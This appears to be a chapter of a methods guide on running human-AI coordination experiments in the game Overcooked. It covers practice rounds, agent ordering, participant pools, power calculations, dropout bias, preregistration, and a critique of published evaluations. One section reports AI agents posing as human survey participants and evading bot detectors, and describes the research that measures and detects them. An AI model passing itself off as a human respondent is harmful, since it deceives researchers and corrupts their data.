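The team wants participants to start the first measured game familiar with the controls and the kitchen but unfamiliar with both agents. Participants first practise alone in Counter Circuit, without a time limit, until they have delivered three soups. Solo practice could teach them to do everything themselves, so they must also put an onion on the central counter and pick it up from the other side.

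Everyone then plays the paid game with the idle cook, before meeting an agent, so that neither agent's habits affect the solo score. If people are still learning the controls, their solo scores will be too low. With the invented scores used earlier, this would inflate the gain for B, which the team measures against the person's solo score. It would not inflate the gain for A, which the team measures against A's own solo score because that is higher than the person's. The practice requirement reduces this risk, and the team can raise it from three soups to five if people in a pilot study are still improving quickly.

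Participants then play four two-minute games with one agent and rate it, then do the same with the other. The team assigns the orders in blocks of four participants, two starting with agent A and two with agent B, so the groups stay almost equal in size even if recruitment stops early. The main outcome is the average score over the four games with each agent. The team reports the first game with each agent separately and calls only that result zero-shot. Four games are too few to show how participants would play once their play stabilized, so the team limits its claim to the first four games with a new partner.

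To guard against unequal carry-over, the team also compares A and B using only the data from each participant's first agent. This comparison is less precise, but nothing learned from the other agent can affect it. The team reports it alongside the main result whether or not the two agree.

The instructions now include this paragraph:

> You will first practise alone, without a time limit, until you deliver three soups. Practice is unpaid. You will then play nine paid games of two minutes each: one in which the cook in the green hat stands still, four with one AI and four with the other. After you rank the cooks, you will play one last game.

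## Recruiting participants and judging whom they represent

A different group of participants could change the results for agents A and B. If the new group is faster with the keyboard, scores might rise by 20 points with both agents, which would leave A's lead unchanged. With another group, A's lead might shrink, or participants might score higher with B.

A reversal, where some group coordinates better with B, matters most to the team because it makes the claim that people coordinate better with A false for that group. It is also easy to miss, because researchers see it only if they compare A and B within each group, which takes background data and many more participants. Splitting a 36-person evaluation like the *CooT* study into two equal groups would leave about 18 people in each. Random assignment doesn't help, because it makes the people who start with A similar to those who start with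 B, but not to anyone outside the study.

### Students and online workers

Economists have mostly experimented on students, and critics doubt that the results apply to other people. For *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave the same paid survey of economic behaviour to almost all the undergraduates at one university, a representative sample of Americans, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Students' behaviour bounded that of the other groups, so a student sample can indicate the least or the most to expect elsewhere. Behaviours that were correlated among students were generally correlated in the other samples too, although people outside the university gave noisier answers. Snowberg told the American Economic Association that the choice of pool does matter when researchers need the actual value of a quantity, such as how much people discount future money.

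Rigotti, Wilson and Gupta (2023), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, asked which participant pool gives researchers the most statistical power for their money. They spent about $1,650 on each of five pools, and every participant made one choice in each of four games. In two games, cooperating earned more whatever the partner did and raised the pair's total, so anyone who defected was probably not paying attention. The other two were prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating with a partner who cooperated cost $7 in one and $3 in the other, and earlier laboratory results suggested that people would cooperate 17 percentage points more often in the $3 game.

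| Pool | Participants | Cost per participant | Inattentive | Extra cooperation when cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 74 | $22.08 | 14% | 12 points |
| Students on Zoom | 74 | $21.75 | 22% | 12 points |
| MTurk | 548 | $3.01 | 55% | None |
| MTurk workers vetted by the company CloudResearch | 541 | $3.23 | 16% | 7 points |
| Prolific | 385 | $4.36 | 18% | 1 point |

Inattention alone would not have made MTurk a bad choice, because the larger sample would have more than made up for it. If inattentive people choose at random, an effect of 17 points shrinks to 0.86 × 17 = 14.6 points in the laboratory and 0.45 × 17 = 7.7 on MTurk. If about half of participants cooperate and different people play each game, the standard error is about 8.2 points with the laboratory's 74 people per game and 3.0 with MTurk's 548. The effect would be 2.5 standard errors on MTurk and 1.8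 in the laboratory.

The larger problem was that even attentive people online responded less to the payoffs. On Prolific, inattention should have reduced the effect only from 17 points to 14, but the effect was 1 point. Prolific participants did respond when Rigotti and colleagues added a game in which cooperation was much less attractive. They cooperated in that game 26 points less often than in the one where cooperation cost least, about half the difference that laboratory results predicted.

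Lower stakes may explain part of this, because only one in ten online pairs received money for their choices. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, paid both of their pools the same amount per point. In their experiment, 100 students and 149 MTurk workers played 24 supergames against a computer that they knew played grim trigger. A selfish player should cooperate if the chance of another round is above 50% and defect if it is below. In the first round, 10% of students and 26% of MTurk workers cooperated when this chance was 10%, and 76% and 74% did when it was 70%. Even with equal stakes, cooperation therefore rose more among students (67 percentage points) than among MTurk workers (48).

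Researchers who looked only at average first-round cooperation would have missed this, because the average was 48% for students and 52% for MTurk workers. Just over half of each group made the mistake of cooperating at least once after defecting, which can't increase a player's payoff against grim trigger.

Duffy and colleagues call the MTurk workers more representative than the students. The workers' average age was 40, compared with 21.5 for the students. But MTurk workers also differ from the country as a whole. According to Snowberg and Yariv's online appendix, 1% of MTurk workers were 65 or older, compared with 13% of the representative sample, and 32% had incomes below $20,000, compared with 17%.

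A difference in generosity between pools can also change the size of a treatment effect. In *Conducting interactive experiments online*, Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017) had groups of four play a public good game in which each player could contribute up to 20 points per round. Players contributed an average of 12.5 points on MTurk and 8.3 in university laboratories, and contributions fell at a similar rate in both. When players could pay to punish each other, average contributions rose to 17.2 on MTurk and 16.3 in the laboratory. The option to punish added about 5 points online and 8 in the laboratory, perhaps because online groups started closer to the maximum.

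Of the people who started playing online, 18% dropped out, and only 53% of the groups finished with all four members. People were more likely to leave just after someone else in their group had left, probably because they got tired of waiting. Experiments with AI partners largely avoid this problem, because the AI doesn't drop out and a person who leaves doesn't disrupt anyone else's game. Researchers who compare human pairs with human-AI pairs may therefore lose more people, and perhaps less patient people, from the human pairs.

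### The same games in Japan and the United States

How differently people treat humans and machines may also depend on where they live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play one of two one-off games and compared them with 604 people from their earlier study in the United States. One game was a prisoner's dilemma. In the other, a trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

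| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The clearest difference is among second players in the trust game. Americans cooperated 41 points less with an AI than with a person, while people in Japan cooperated 10 points less. Different expectations about the partner can't explain this, because second players knew the first player had already trusted them.

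Karpus and colleagues write that the tendency to exploit machines is absent in Japan, but their data support only the weaker claim that it is smaller there. The 10-point gap in Japan was not statistically significant, but they calculate that, with both games combined, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. Even the weaker claim depends on the trust game, because the prisoner's dilemma gave no clear evidence that the countries differed.

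The reason for the difference is also uncertain. Participants who had exploited an AI reported more guilt in Japan than in the United States, averaging 2.5 and 0.7 respectively on a scale from 0 to 6. But the instructions differed slightly. The English version described the AI as "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions" and aware of the points each player could earn. The Japanese version, read literally, described an AI that cares about outcomes as people do and is aware of the "bonuses" each could earn. This wording may have made it easier to imagine that the AI had something to lose. Participants in Japan may also have been more likely to assume that someone received the AI's earnings, although nobody did in either country, a possibility that Karpus and colleagues also raise.

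### Experience with AI and with games

Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They asked participants about age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory or economics, but not about experience with AI. If attitudes have changed as more people use AI, repeating the study today could produce different gaps in both countries. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) warn that attempts to change people's behaviour can have different effects across settings and populations. A population's experience with AI can also change within a few years. Researchers should therefore report their data collection dates and run human and AI conditions at the same time, rather than compare new results for an AI partner with old results for a human one.

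A single question about familiarity with AI is too vague. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may expect an AI to understand what they want, and so may wait for an Overcooked agent that can't read their messages. Someone used to computer-controlled teammates in video games may expect little help and work around the agent from the start. Researchers should ask about the two kinds of experience separately.

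Participants' gaming skill can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A often leaves onions on the central counter for its partner, while agent B fetches most of its own. Experienced players pick up A's onions, but novices don't notice them. The table shows invented average scores for the two groups.

| | With A | With B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced players | 140 | 120 | +20 |
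| Novices | 70 | 80 | −10 |

If a share *p* of the sample is experienced, A's average lead is 20*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 10, so A has the higher average when more than a third of participants are experienced. In a student sample with 60% experienced players, people average 112 points with A and 104 with B. In an online sample with 20%, they average 84 with A and 88 with B. Two teams could publish opposite results about the same agents and both be right about their own participants. Larger samples would make each team more confident without resolving the disagreement.

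Researchers can estimate the result for another population by weighting each group's difference by the group's share of that population. For example, if experienced users average 20 points higher with agent A and inexperienced users average 10 points higher with agent B, A's expected lead in a population where 40% of users are experienced is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 points. Researchers should still publish both differences, because the average hides that 60% of users belong to a group that does better with B. Weighting also can't make up for people missing from the sample. If almost nobody in the sample is over 65, researchers can't tell which agent suits that age group.

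### Bots, AI assistants and repeat participants

A supposedly human participant in an online study of human-AI cooperation may be an AI. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* distinguishes AI agents that pose as participants from real participants who use a language model as an assistant. MTurk and Prolific prohibit both, but these bans alone do not stop people who want easy money.

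AI agents can take part in online studies. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* describes an AI respondent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that evaded detection 99.8% of the time. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) includes videos of bots, made with prompting alone, taking part in three typical behavioural experiments.

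It is less clear how often AI agents take part in real studies. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. An automated check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk, but at most 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests that they came from older scripted bots rather than modern AI agents. Differences between platforms in the quality of human participants affected the data several times more than AI agents or AI-assisted answers did. Platforms that recruit participants directly had better data than marketplaces.

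According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detection tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans in a test. But Prolific built the tool and funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the result without access to the tool. The test also used only five AI systems, so it can't show whether the tool would catch an agent designed to evade it. The low figures for platforms other than MTurk are therefore reassuring about common bots but not about the most capable ones.

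Ordinary quality checks are a weak defence against bots. When the researchers gave the survey to three chatbots, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all measures, so a comprehension quiz would not keep them out. Neither a failed check nor an unusual response time proves that a participant is a bot. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* points out that people also have lapses of attention. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets partly because of unusual response times, but later accepted a critic's argument that these patterns were insufficient evidence.

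Even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the participants it flags when cheating is rare. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a tool that uses signs such as copying, pasting and switching tabs to flag answers that may be AI-written. In Prolific's tests, 98.7% of the answers it flagged involved AI, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 participants use AI and the tool catches them all. At the same error rate, it would also flag about 6 of the 990 honest participants, so only 10 of the 16 flagged participants (63%) would have used AI. Researchers should look more closely at flagged answers before concluding that a participant used AI.

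A fast game offers some protection against participants who use AI to play for them. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, which also had defences against bots, human opponents typically took 0.68 seconds to place a bid. An AI agent that examines a picture of the screen before every key press may be too slow for Overcooked. But a participant could ask an AI to write a program that plays the game, and a chatbot to answer the questionnaire afterwards. A laboratory where staff can see who is playing remains the safest option when a result depends on every participant being human.

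Studies also need safeguards against repeat participation. Arechar and colleagues blocked internet addresses that had already connected to their server, so that one person could not use two browsers to control two players in the same group. They also excluded workers who had taken part in earlier sessions. A repeat participant in an Overcooked study already knows the agents, so their first game is no longer a zero-shot result. Some online workers have also done hundreds of studies, and may have learned what researchers tend to look for or become suspicious after being deceived.

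### Recruitment for agents A and B

The team recruits adults in the United States through Prolific, which is cheaper than a laboratory and reaches more people who rarely play games. Rigotti and colleagues found that participants on Prolific responded weakly to payoffs, but this matters less here because the team doesn't measure how people react to small changes in a dilemma. It also soon becomes obvious when a participant in Overcooked stops paying attention, because their cook stands idle.

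The team first runs a short, paid survey about hobbies and technology, with one question about how often people play video games. The team doesn't reveal which answers lead to an invitation, because people might lie to qualify. It then invites equal numbers of people who play at least once a week and people who play less often, and assigns the order of A and B separately within each group. The main result is the average over all participants, so it describes an even mix of the two groups. The team also reports A's lead in each group so readers can calculate the result for a different mix.

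| When | What the team records |
|---|---|
| First survey | Age, gaming habits, use of AI chatbots, experience with computer-controlled teammates |
| Before meeting an agent | Time needed to deliver three practice soups, score with the idle cook |
| After the last game | Earlier experience with Overcooked, participation in similar studies, any help received |
| Throughout | Date, type of keyboard, key presses and their timing |

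The score with the idle cook helps check what people say about their gaming. Some novices will give up before they deliver the three soups required in practice. This can't favour A or B, because they leave before meeting either agent, but the results will represent novices who are more skilled or more patient than novices in general. The team therefore reports how many people in each group quit during practice.

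Anyone who took part in a pilot study is ineligible. The team adds this paragraph to the instructions, and at the end asks participants whether they had any help:

> Please play every game and answer every question yourself, without help from another person, an AI or any other program. We want to see how people play, including people who find the game difficult. At the end, we will ask whether you had any help. Your answer to that question will not affect your pay.

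## Sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis

If 32 people each play eight games of Overcooked, researchers get 256 scores, but the scores are not independent. Someone quick with the keyboard tends to score well in all eight games, so another game with the same person adds less information than a game with a new person. A statistical test that treats the scores as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

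### The independent unit

The independent unit is the smallest part of an experiment whose results don't depend on those of any other part. This is the person when one person plays with an agent, but the pair when two people play together, because each affects the other's results. Ferraz and Houf therefore based the uncertainty of their auction results on 1,033 pairs, not on 1,395 participants or about 31,000 rounds. If people change partners during a session, they can influence each other indirectly, so the unit may be the whole session.

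Suppose 16 of the 32 people play all eight games with agent A, and the other 16 play with agent B. The correlation between any two games by the same person is 0.5, meaning that half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. For comparing the groups, the 256 games carry as much information as this many independent ones:

256 / (1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5) = 256 / 4.5 ≈ 57

Treating the 256 games as independent makes the standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) too small by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1. If A and B were equally good, the test would show a "significant" difference at the 5% level more than a third of the time.

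Longer sessions would add little, because these 32 people can never provide more information than 32/0.5 = 64 independent games, however many they play. If 64 people play four games each, the total is again 256, but those games provide as much information as about 102 independent ones.

An experiment with few independent units can still give a clear result if the effect has the same direction in all of them. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports on 24 rooms in eight blocks. The preregistered main analysis used the block as its unit, so it compared two types of room using eight differences, one per block. All eight had the same sign, which would happen by chance only about once in 128 experiments if the type of room made no difference.

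### How many participants the comparison needs

To plan the comparison of A and B, the team assumes that people's average scores with an agent have a standard deviation of 40 points, and that a person's averages with A and B have a correlation of 0.5. The smallest difference worth detecting is one soup, or 20 points. The team wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is 20 points.

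With a two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). To detect a 20-point difference, the standard error can therefore be at most 20/2.8 = 7.1 points.

If each person meets only one agent, with *n* people per group, the variance of the difference between the group averages is 40²/*n* + 40²/*n* = 3,200/*n*. The standard error is the square root of this and must be no more than 20/2.8, so *n* must be at least 3,200 × (2.8/20)² = 62.7. The team needs 63 people per group, or 126 in total.

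If each person meets both agents, the team analyses the difference between each person's two averages. The variance of these differences is 40² + 40² − 2 × 0.5 × 40 × 40 = 1,600, so their standard deviation is 40 and the standard error is 40/√*n*. This means *n* must be at least 1,600 × (2.8/20)² = 31.4, so 32 people are enough, about a quarter of the previous total. With exact calculations for small samples, the team needs one or two more people.

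The table shows how the numbers change with the assumptions.

| Standard deviation | Correlation | People needed if each meets both agents | People needed if each meets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 32 | 126 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 51 | 126 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 13 | 126 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 71 | 284 |

A pilot study can provide rough values for the standard deviation and the correlation, but the difference to detect should be the smallest one that would matter. Published effects are often too large to use for this purpose. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated 26 experiments from Amazon Mechanical Turk and found effects that averaged 45% of the original size. If a published lead of 20 points were really 9, a study with 32 participants would have about a 25% chance of detecting it, and would need 155 participants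 for an 80% chance. To allow for such overestimates, the replications used samples large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting two thirds of the original effect.

### One agent or a training method

Training an agent involves chance, so training with the same method but a different random seed produces a different agent. A team that tests one agent from each of two methods can make claims about those agents, but not about the methods.

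Suppose a method is used to train several agents, and the average score people get with each agent has a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs. Two of these agents would then differ by at least 20 points about one time in six. A test with enough participants would correctly detect this difference, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the training method.

To compare the methods, the team could train five agents with each and randomly assign each of its 32 participants one agent from each method. The variance of the estimated difference would be

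40²/32 + 10²/5 + 10²/5 = 50 + 20 + 20 = 90

The standard error rises from √50 = 7.1 to √(50 + 40) = 9.5 points. Adding participants reduces only the first term, so with five runs per method the standard error can't fall below √40 = 6.3. To get back to 7.1, the team would need 160 participants with five runs per method, or 54 participants with ten.

Extra training runs may cost less than extra participants. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one agent takes roughly a day, and its human study drew agents from five runs of each method.

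Researchers also shouldn't compare the best run of their own method with a single run of another. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five runs is on average about 12 points better than a typical one, which could produce much of the 20-point lead the team is looking for.

### Choosing a test

When everyone plays with both agents, a paired test is appropriate. It takes the difference between each person's two averages and checks whether the mean difference is distinguishable from zero. When different people play with each agent, an unpaired test compares the two group averages.

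The wrong formula can also make results look less certain than they are. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), 69 of 182 participants played with both of two AI partners, and they supplied 88% of the plays with each. People's failure rate was 14.4% with one partner and 34.4% with the other. This difference is 17.5 standard errors from zero under a formula that accounts for the shared participants, but only 6.3 under a formula for separate groups. Two people who played unusually often caused most of the discrepancy. Without them, the figures are 15.9 and 14.9. Giving each participant equal weight prevents a few people from having this much influence.

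A mixed model can handle several sources of variation at once. For the comparison of A and B, it could be

score = μ + β(agent is A) + γ(second agent) + *u* + *v*(agent is A) + ε

The brackets equal 1 or 0, as in the auction regression. The constant μ is the average score with B when B comes first, β is A's average lead, and γ is the effect of practice with the first agent. The term *u* is how far a person's scores are above or below average, *v* is how far A's lead for that person is above or below β, and ε is the remaining variation between games. Researchers often leave out *v*, which assumes that A's lead is the same for everyone. If it isn't, the standard error will be too small. To compare training methods, they also need a term for the training run.

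If everyone completes every game, the mixed model and a paired test on each person's averages give nearly the same result. The paired test is easier to explain and check, so the mixed model is worth using mainly when games are missing or the team tests several runs.

Some outcomes are skewed, with a few extreme values that pull the mean away from the typical result. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, the two agents' median balances were 17 points apart, but their means were 183 points apart (+171 for the agent trained to play optimally and −12 for the imitating one). The mean reflects total earnings and the median reflects a typical session, so researchers should choose between them before they see the data.

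Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval without assuming that the outcome follows a bell curve. Researchers randomly draw participants from their data with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. They must keep each participant's games together, because drawing games individually would treat games by the same participant as independent.

### Several comparisons and claims of equality

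A team that runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, when no real differences exist, has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that fails. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, only the first passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167, but all three pass Holm's thresholds of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05.

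Researchers who name one main outcome in advance don't need to correct its test for the other outcomes. They also don't need a correction when a claim requires several tests to all succeed, because each added requirement makes a false claim less likely.

A non-significant difference between two partners doesn't show that they are equally good, since it can also come from a small sample. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless call two such results "statistically equivalent". An equivalence test requires researchers to set a margin in advance, such as one soup. They can then claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference is within that margin.

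With 32 participants and a standard error of 7.1, this interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate. If A's estimated lead is 5 points, the interval runs from −7 to 17, so the agents are equivalent to within one soup. If the lead is 10 points, the interval runs from −2 to 22, and the team can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. The team needs about 35 participants for an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal agents are within one soup of each other, and about 137 for a margin of half a soup.

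### People who quit or stand idle

Researchers often drop participants who quit or stop playing, which can bias the comparison if the partner affects who quits. Suppose 100 people play with agent A and another 100 with agent B, and half of each group are novices. The agents are equally good, so experienced players average 120 points with either and novices average 60. But B is more frustrating, and 20 of the novices playing with it give up. If the researchers drop those 20 and the remaining novices still average 60, B's overall average is 97.5 points and A's is 90, so B wrongly appears to be the better partner.

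| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced players who finish | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Novices who finish | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Average if everyone had finished | 90 | 90 |
| Average of those who finish | 90 | 97.5 |

B now appears 7.5 points better because it made people who would have scored badly drop out. The share of experienced players among those who finish is 12.5 percentage points higher with B, and experienced players score 60 points higher, so the bias is 0.125 × 60 = 7.5 points.

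Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias. If 20 experienced players also got bored and left A, the average with A would fall to 82.5. Both groups would have lost 20% of their members, but B would appear 15 points better.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) shows that selecting participants or adjusting estimates based on a variable the treatment could have changed can bias a result in either direction and by any amount. The paper found this practice in 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals, and about a quarter of the 75 dropped participants based on such a variable.

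*The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) found that dropout in online studies is common and often differs between conditions. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes one of their experiments, in which some participants had to justify their views on gun control. In this group, 36% dropped out, mostly opponents of gun control, while nobody in the control group did. Among those who remained, defending their views seemed to have made people more supportive of restrictions.

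Dropout can also distort comparisons between human and AI partners, since human pairs tend to lose more people. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), an experiment in which people made advertisements with another person or an AI, excluded 83 of its human pairs (14%) because a partner quit or ran out of time. If the people in those pairs were less committed than most, the remaining human pairs will look better than a typical pair. The researchers compared the remaining groups on characteristics such as age and gender, but groups that match on those could still differ in commitment.

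A within-subjects design reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The people who quit while playing with B may be those who would have done much better with A, in which case leaving them out makes A's lead look smaller.

Researchers can safely exclude people for reasons recorded before they meet an agent, such as failing to finish practice. After that, they should keep everyone, including those who stand idle, because giving up on a partner is one way people respond to it. They can also try to prevent dropout. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two simple instructions, including one about the importance of not quitting midway.

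If some people quit, researchers can calculate how much the missing results could change the average. Suppose 60 of 64 participants finish and average 20 points more with A. If each of the other four could have scored up to 60 points higher or lower with A, A's average lead among all 64 is between 15 and 22.5 points, so the missing results would hardly change the conclusion.

### Replication rates in economics and psychology

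As noted in the introduction, Gneezy credits economists' rules for the field's higher replication rate (61%, against 36% in psychology). According to *Predicting replicability*, the 61% comes from only 18 findings, all from two top economics journals, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 36% to 83%.

A larger project found no such advantage for economics. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They succeeded for 42.5% of 24 economics papers and 49.0% of 58 psychology papers, and replication rates did not differ significantly across the six disciplines. Replication rates therefore no longer provide much support for the economists' rules. They don't show that the rules are useless, because the economics papers included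 finance and the project was not limited to experiments.

These percentages also depend on what counts as success. The project's headline rate, 49.3% across all papers, counts a replication as successful only if its result was significant and in the original direction. Across 13 measures of success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the data and concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to tell whether a finding replicated.

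The evidence on effect sizes is more useful for planning. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they chose only positive results to replicate, and these are more likely to be overestimates.

Online experiments replicate at a similar rate. Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated 14 of the 26 they tested (54%), but the sample was not random. They chose 24 of the experiments because researchers betting on the outcomes considered them the most or least likely to replicate.

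A successful replication doesn't prove that the original interpretation was right. If novices quit because B frustrates them and the researchers drop them from the analysis, a second team that follows the same procedure will probably get the same misleading result.

### Preregistration and sharing

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for the study before collecting data, so that readers can tell if researchers chose an outcome, exclusion rule or test because it gave the result they wanted. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams checked 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. About three quarters of the teams' reports covered preregistered work. Over 90% of the plans specified the sample size, main outcome, statistical model and exclusion criteria, but fewer than half covered data cleaning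 and fewer than 10% covered corrections for multiple tests. Similarly, Ferraz and Houf's plan named the outcomes but not the method for calculating confidence intervals and p-values.

Of the 50 preregistered cases, 42 departed from the plan, and 17 of those did not disclose any departure. Changing a plan can be sensible, for instance when a software fault ruins some games, but readers need to know about it. A useful plan for an Overcooked study would specify the independent unit, how to handle unfinished games, and which runs of each agent people will play with.

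Sharing only the final data leaves out the steps where researchers make many of these choices. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of results from the final datasets but only 28.4% from the raw data. Clear documentation may also help. Of the packages with a clear guide to their contents, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of the others. However, this difference may be because careful researchers are more likely to write clear guides.

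Researchers who run an Overcooked experiment should share the record of every move, the scoring code, the game software and the instructions. They should also share the trained agents, because retraining them from a published description would produce different agents. Other researchers could then test the same agents with new participants, or measure what the agents achieve when paired with a partner that does nothing.

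AI has made shared research material much easier to check. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to check 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, though some may be too small to affect the conclusions.

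### The analysis plan for agents A and B

The team needs 32 people to detect a lead of one soup. It recruits 32 frequent and 32 infrequent players so that it can also report A's lead separately for each group. With all 64 people, the standard error of the overall lead is 5 points, which gives the team 80% power to detect a lead of 14 points. The comparison using only each person's first agent has a standard error of 10 points, so the team can reliably detect only leads of about 28 points or more with it.

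The team has trained only one agent with each method, so its claim is about A and B, not the methods. It preregisters this plan:

> We will recruit until 32 people who play video games at least once a week and 32 who play less often have started a game with their first agent. We will not replace anyone who quits after that. The unit of analysis is the participant, and the main outcome is the participant's average score over four games with A minus their average over four games with B. We will test this difference with a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level. We will exclude people only for reasons recorded before they meet an agent. The main analysis will include people who stand idle or report having had help, and we will also report the result without them. If anyone quits, we will report how far the missing games could change the result. We will say that people coordinate better with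 A only if both the score and the gain over the better solo score are significantly higher with A. We will say that people score equally well with A and B only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores lies between −20 and +20 points. All other comparisons are exploratory.

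## How published Overcooked evaluations measure up

Researchers who introduce a new Overcooked agent usually want to show that people score higher with it than with older agents. Some faults in their experiments could rank the wrong agent first. Others make the winner's lead look larger, smaller or more certain than it is, without changing the ranking.

The table compares eight evaluations from 2019 to 2026. *PECAN* (2023), the only one not already introduced, tested an agent that estimates its partner's skill and adjusts its play. A dash means the description of the human study doesn't include that detail.

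| Study | Participants | Pay depends on score | Practice | Order of agents | Human partners | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60, MTurk | – | – | One agent each | Pairs, recorded separately | Game |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114, Prolific | Yes, for every dish | Alone | Random | None | Person |
| *PECAN* | 15 | Yes, for the top five | With a dummy agent | – | None | – |
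| Li and colleagues | 130 students | Yes, for reaching targets | With an AI | Random | None | – |
| *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* | 25, Prolific | No | Alone | Random | One expert | Person |
| *CooT* | 36 | – | – | Random | None | – |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40, Prolific | – | – | Random | None | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73, Prolific | No | Tutorial | – | None | – |

Five of the seven studies in which participants played with several agents report randomizing the order of the agents, and five of all eight studies let participants practice first. No description mentions a preregistered plan. Sample sizes have not grown since 2021, and the 2026 test of state blocking also had only 40 participants.

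### Checking the 2019 study

Carroll and colleagues paired each of their 60 participants with an agent trained by self-play, in a small population of agents, or with a model of human play. Everyone played five layouts in the same order. People scored higher with the human-model agent than with either of the other agents on three layouts. On the remaining two layouts, they scored about as high with it as with the better of the other agents.

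Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games after reviewing the recordings. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspect that these participants wanted to see where the agent would break, since they knew it was an AI. Paying participants for each soup would have given them a reason not to test the agent this way.

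An annoying agent may provoke more of this behaviour, so these exclusions could bias the comparison. The researchers also published the result with the uncooperative games included. The human-model agent still led, but its advantage over self-play was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01).

If 60 people each played five layouts once, there were 300 games. The main analysis had 224 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. It estimated about eight quantities, which implies about 232 games. The 41 removed games explain only part of the missing 68. Some participants may have quit early, which would matter if one agent made quitting more likely.

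The number 224 also shows that the test counted games. A test that treated 60 people in three groups as the independent units would have had 57 degrees of freedom. With three groups, readers can recalculate the p-value from the test statistic F and the degrees of freedom d:

p = (1 + 2F/d)^(−d/2)

The main analysis reported F = 6.49, so p is about 0.002. But each person contributed about 3.9 games. If games by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 2.9 × 0.5 = 2.45. Dividing F by this factor and setting d to 57 gives p = 0.08. With a correlation of 0.2, p would be 0.02. The analysis that put games back also contains a small error. The paper prints p < 0.01 for F = 4.10 and d = 250, but the correct value is 0.018.

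Counting games as independent affects how certain the result looks, but not which agent had the highest average. A later study by Strouse and colleagues resolved most of the remaining doubt. They built their own version of the game, trained their own human-model and self-play agents, and tested them with 114 new participants. People delivered significantly more dishes with the human-model agent than with the self-play agent (p < 0.001).

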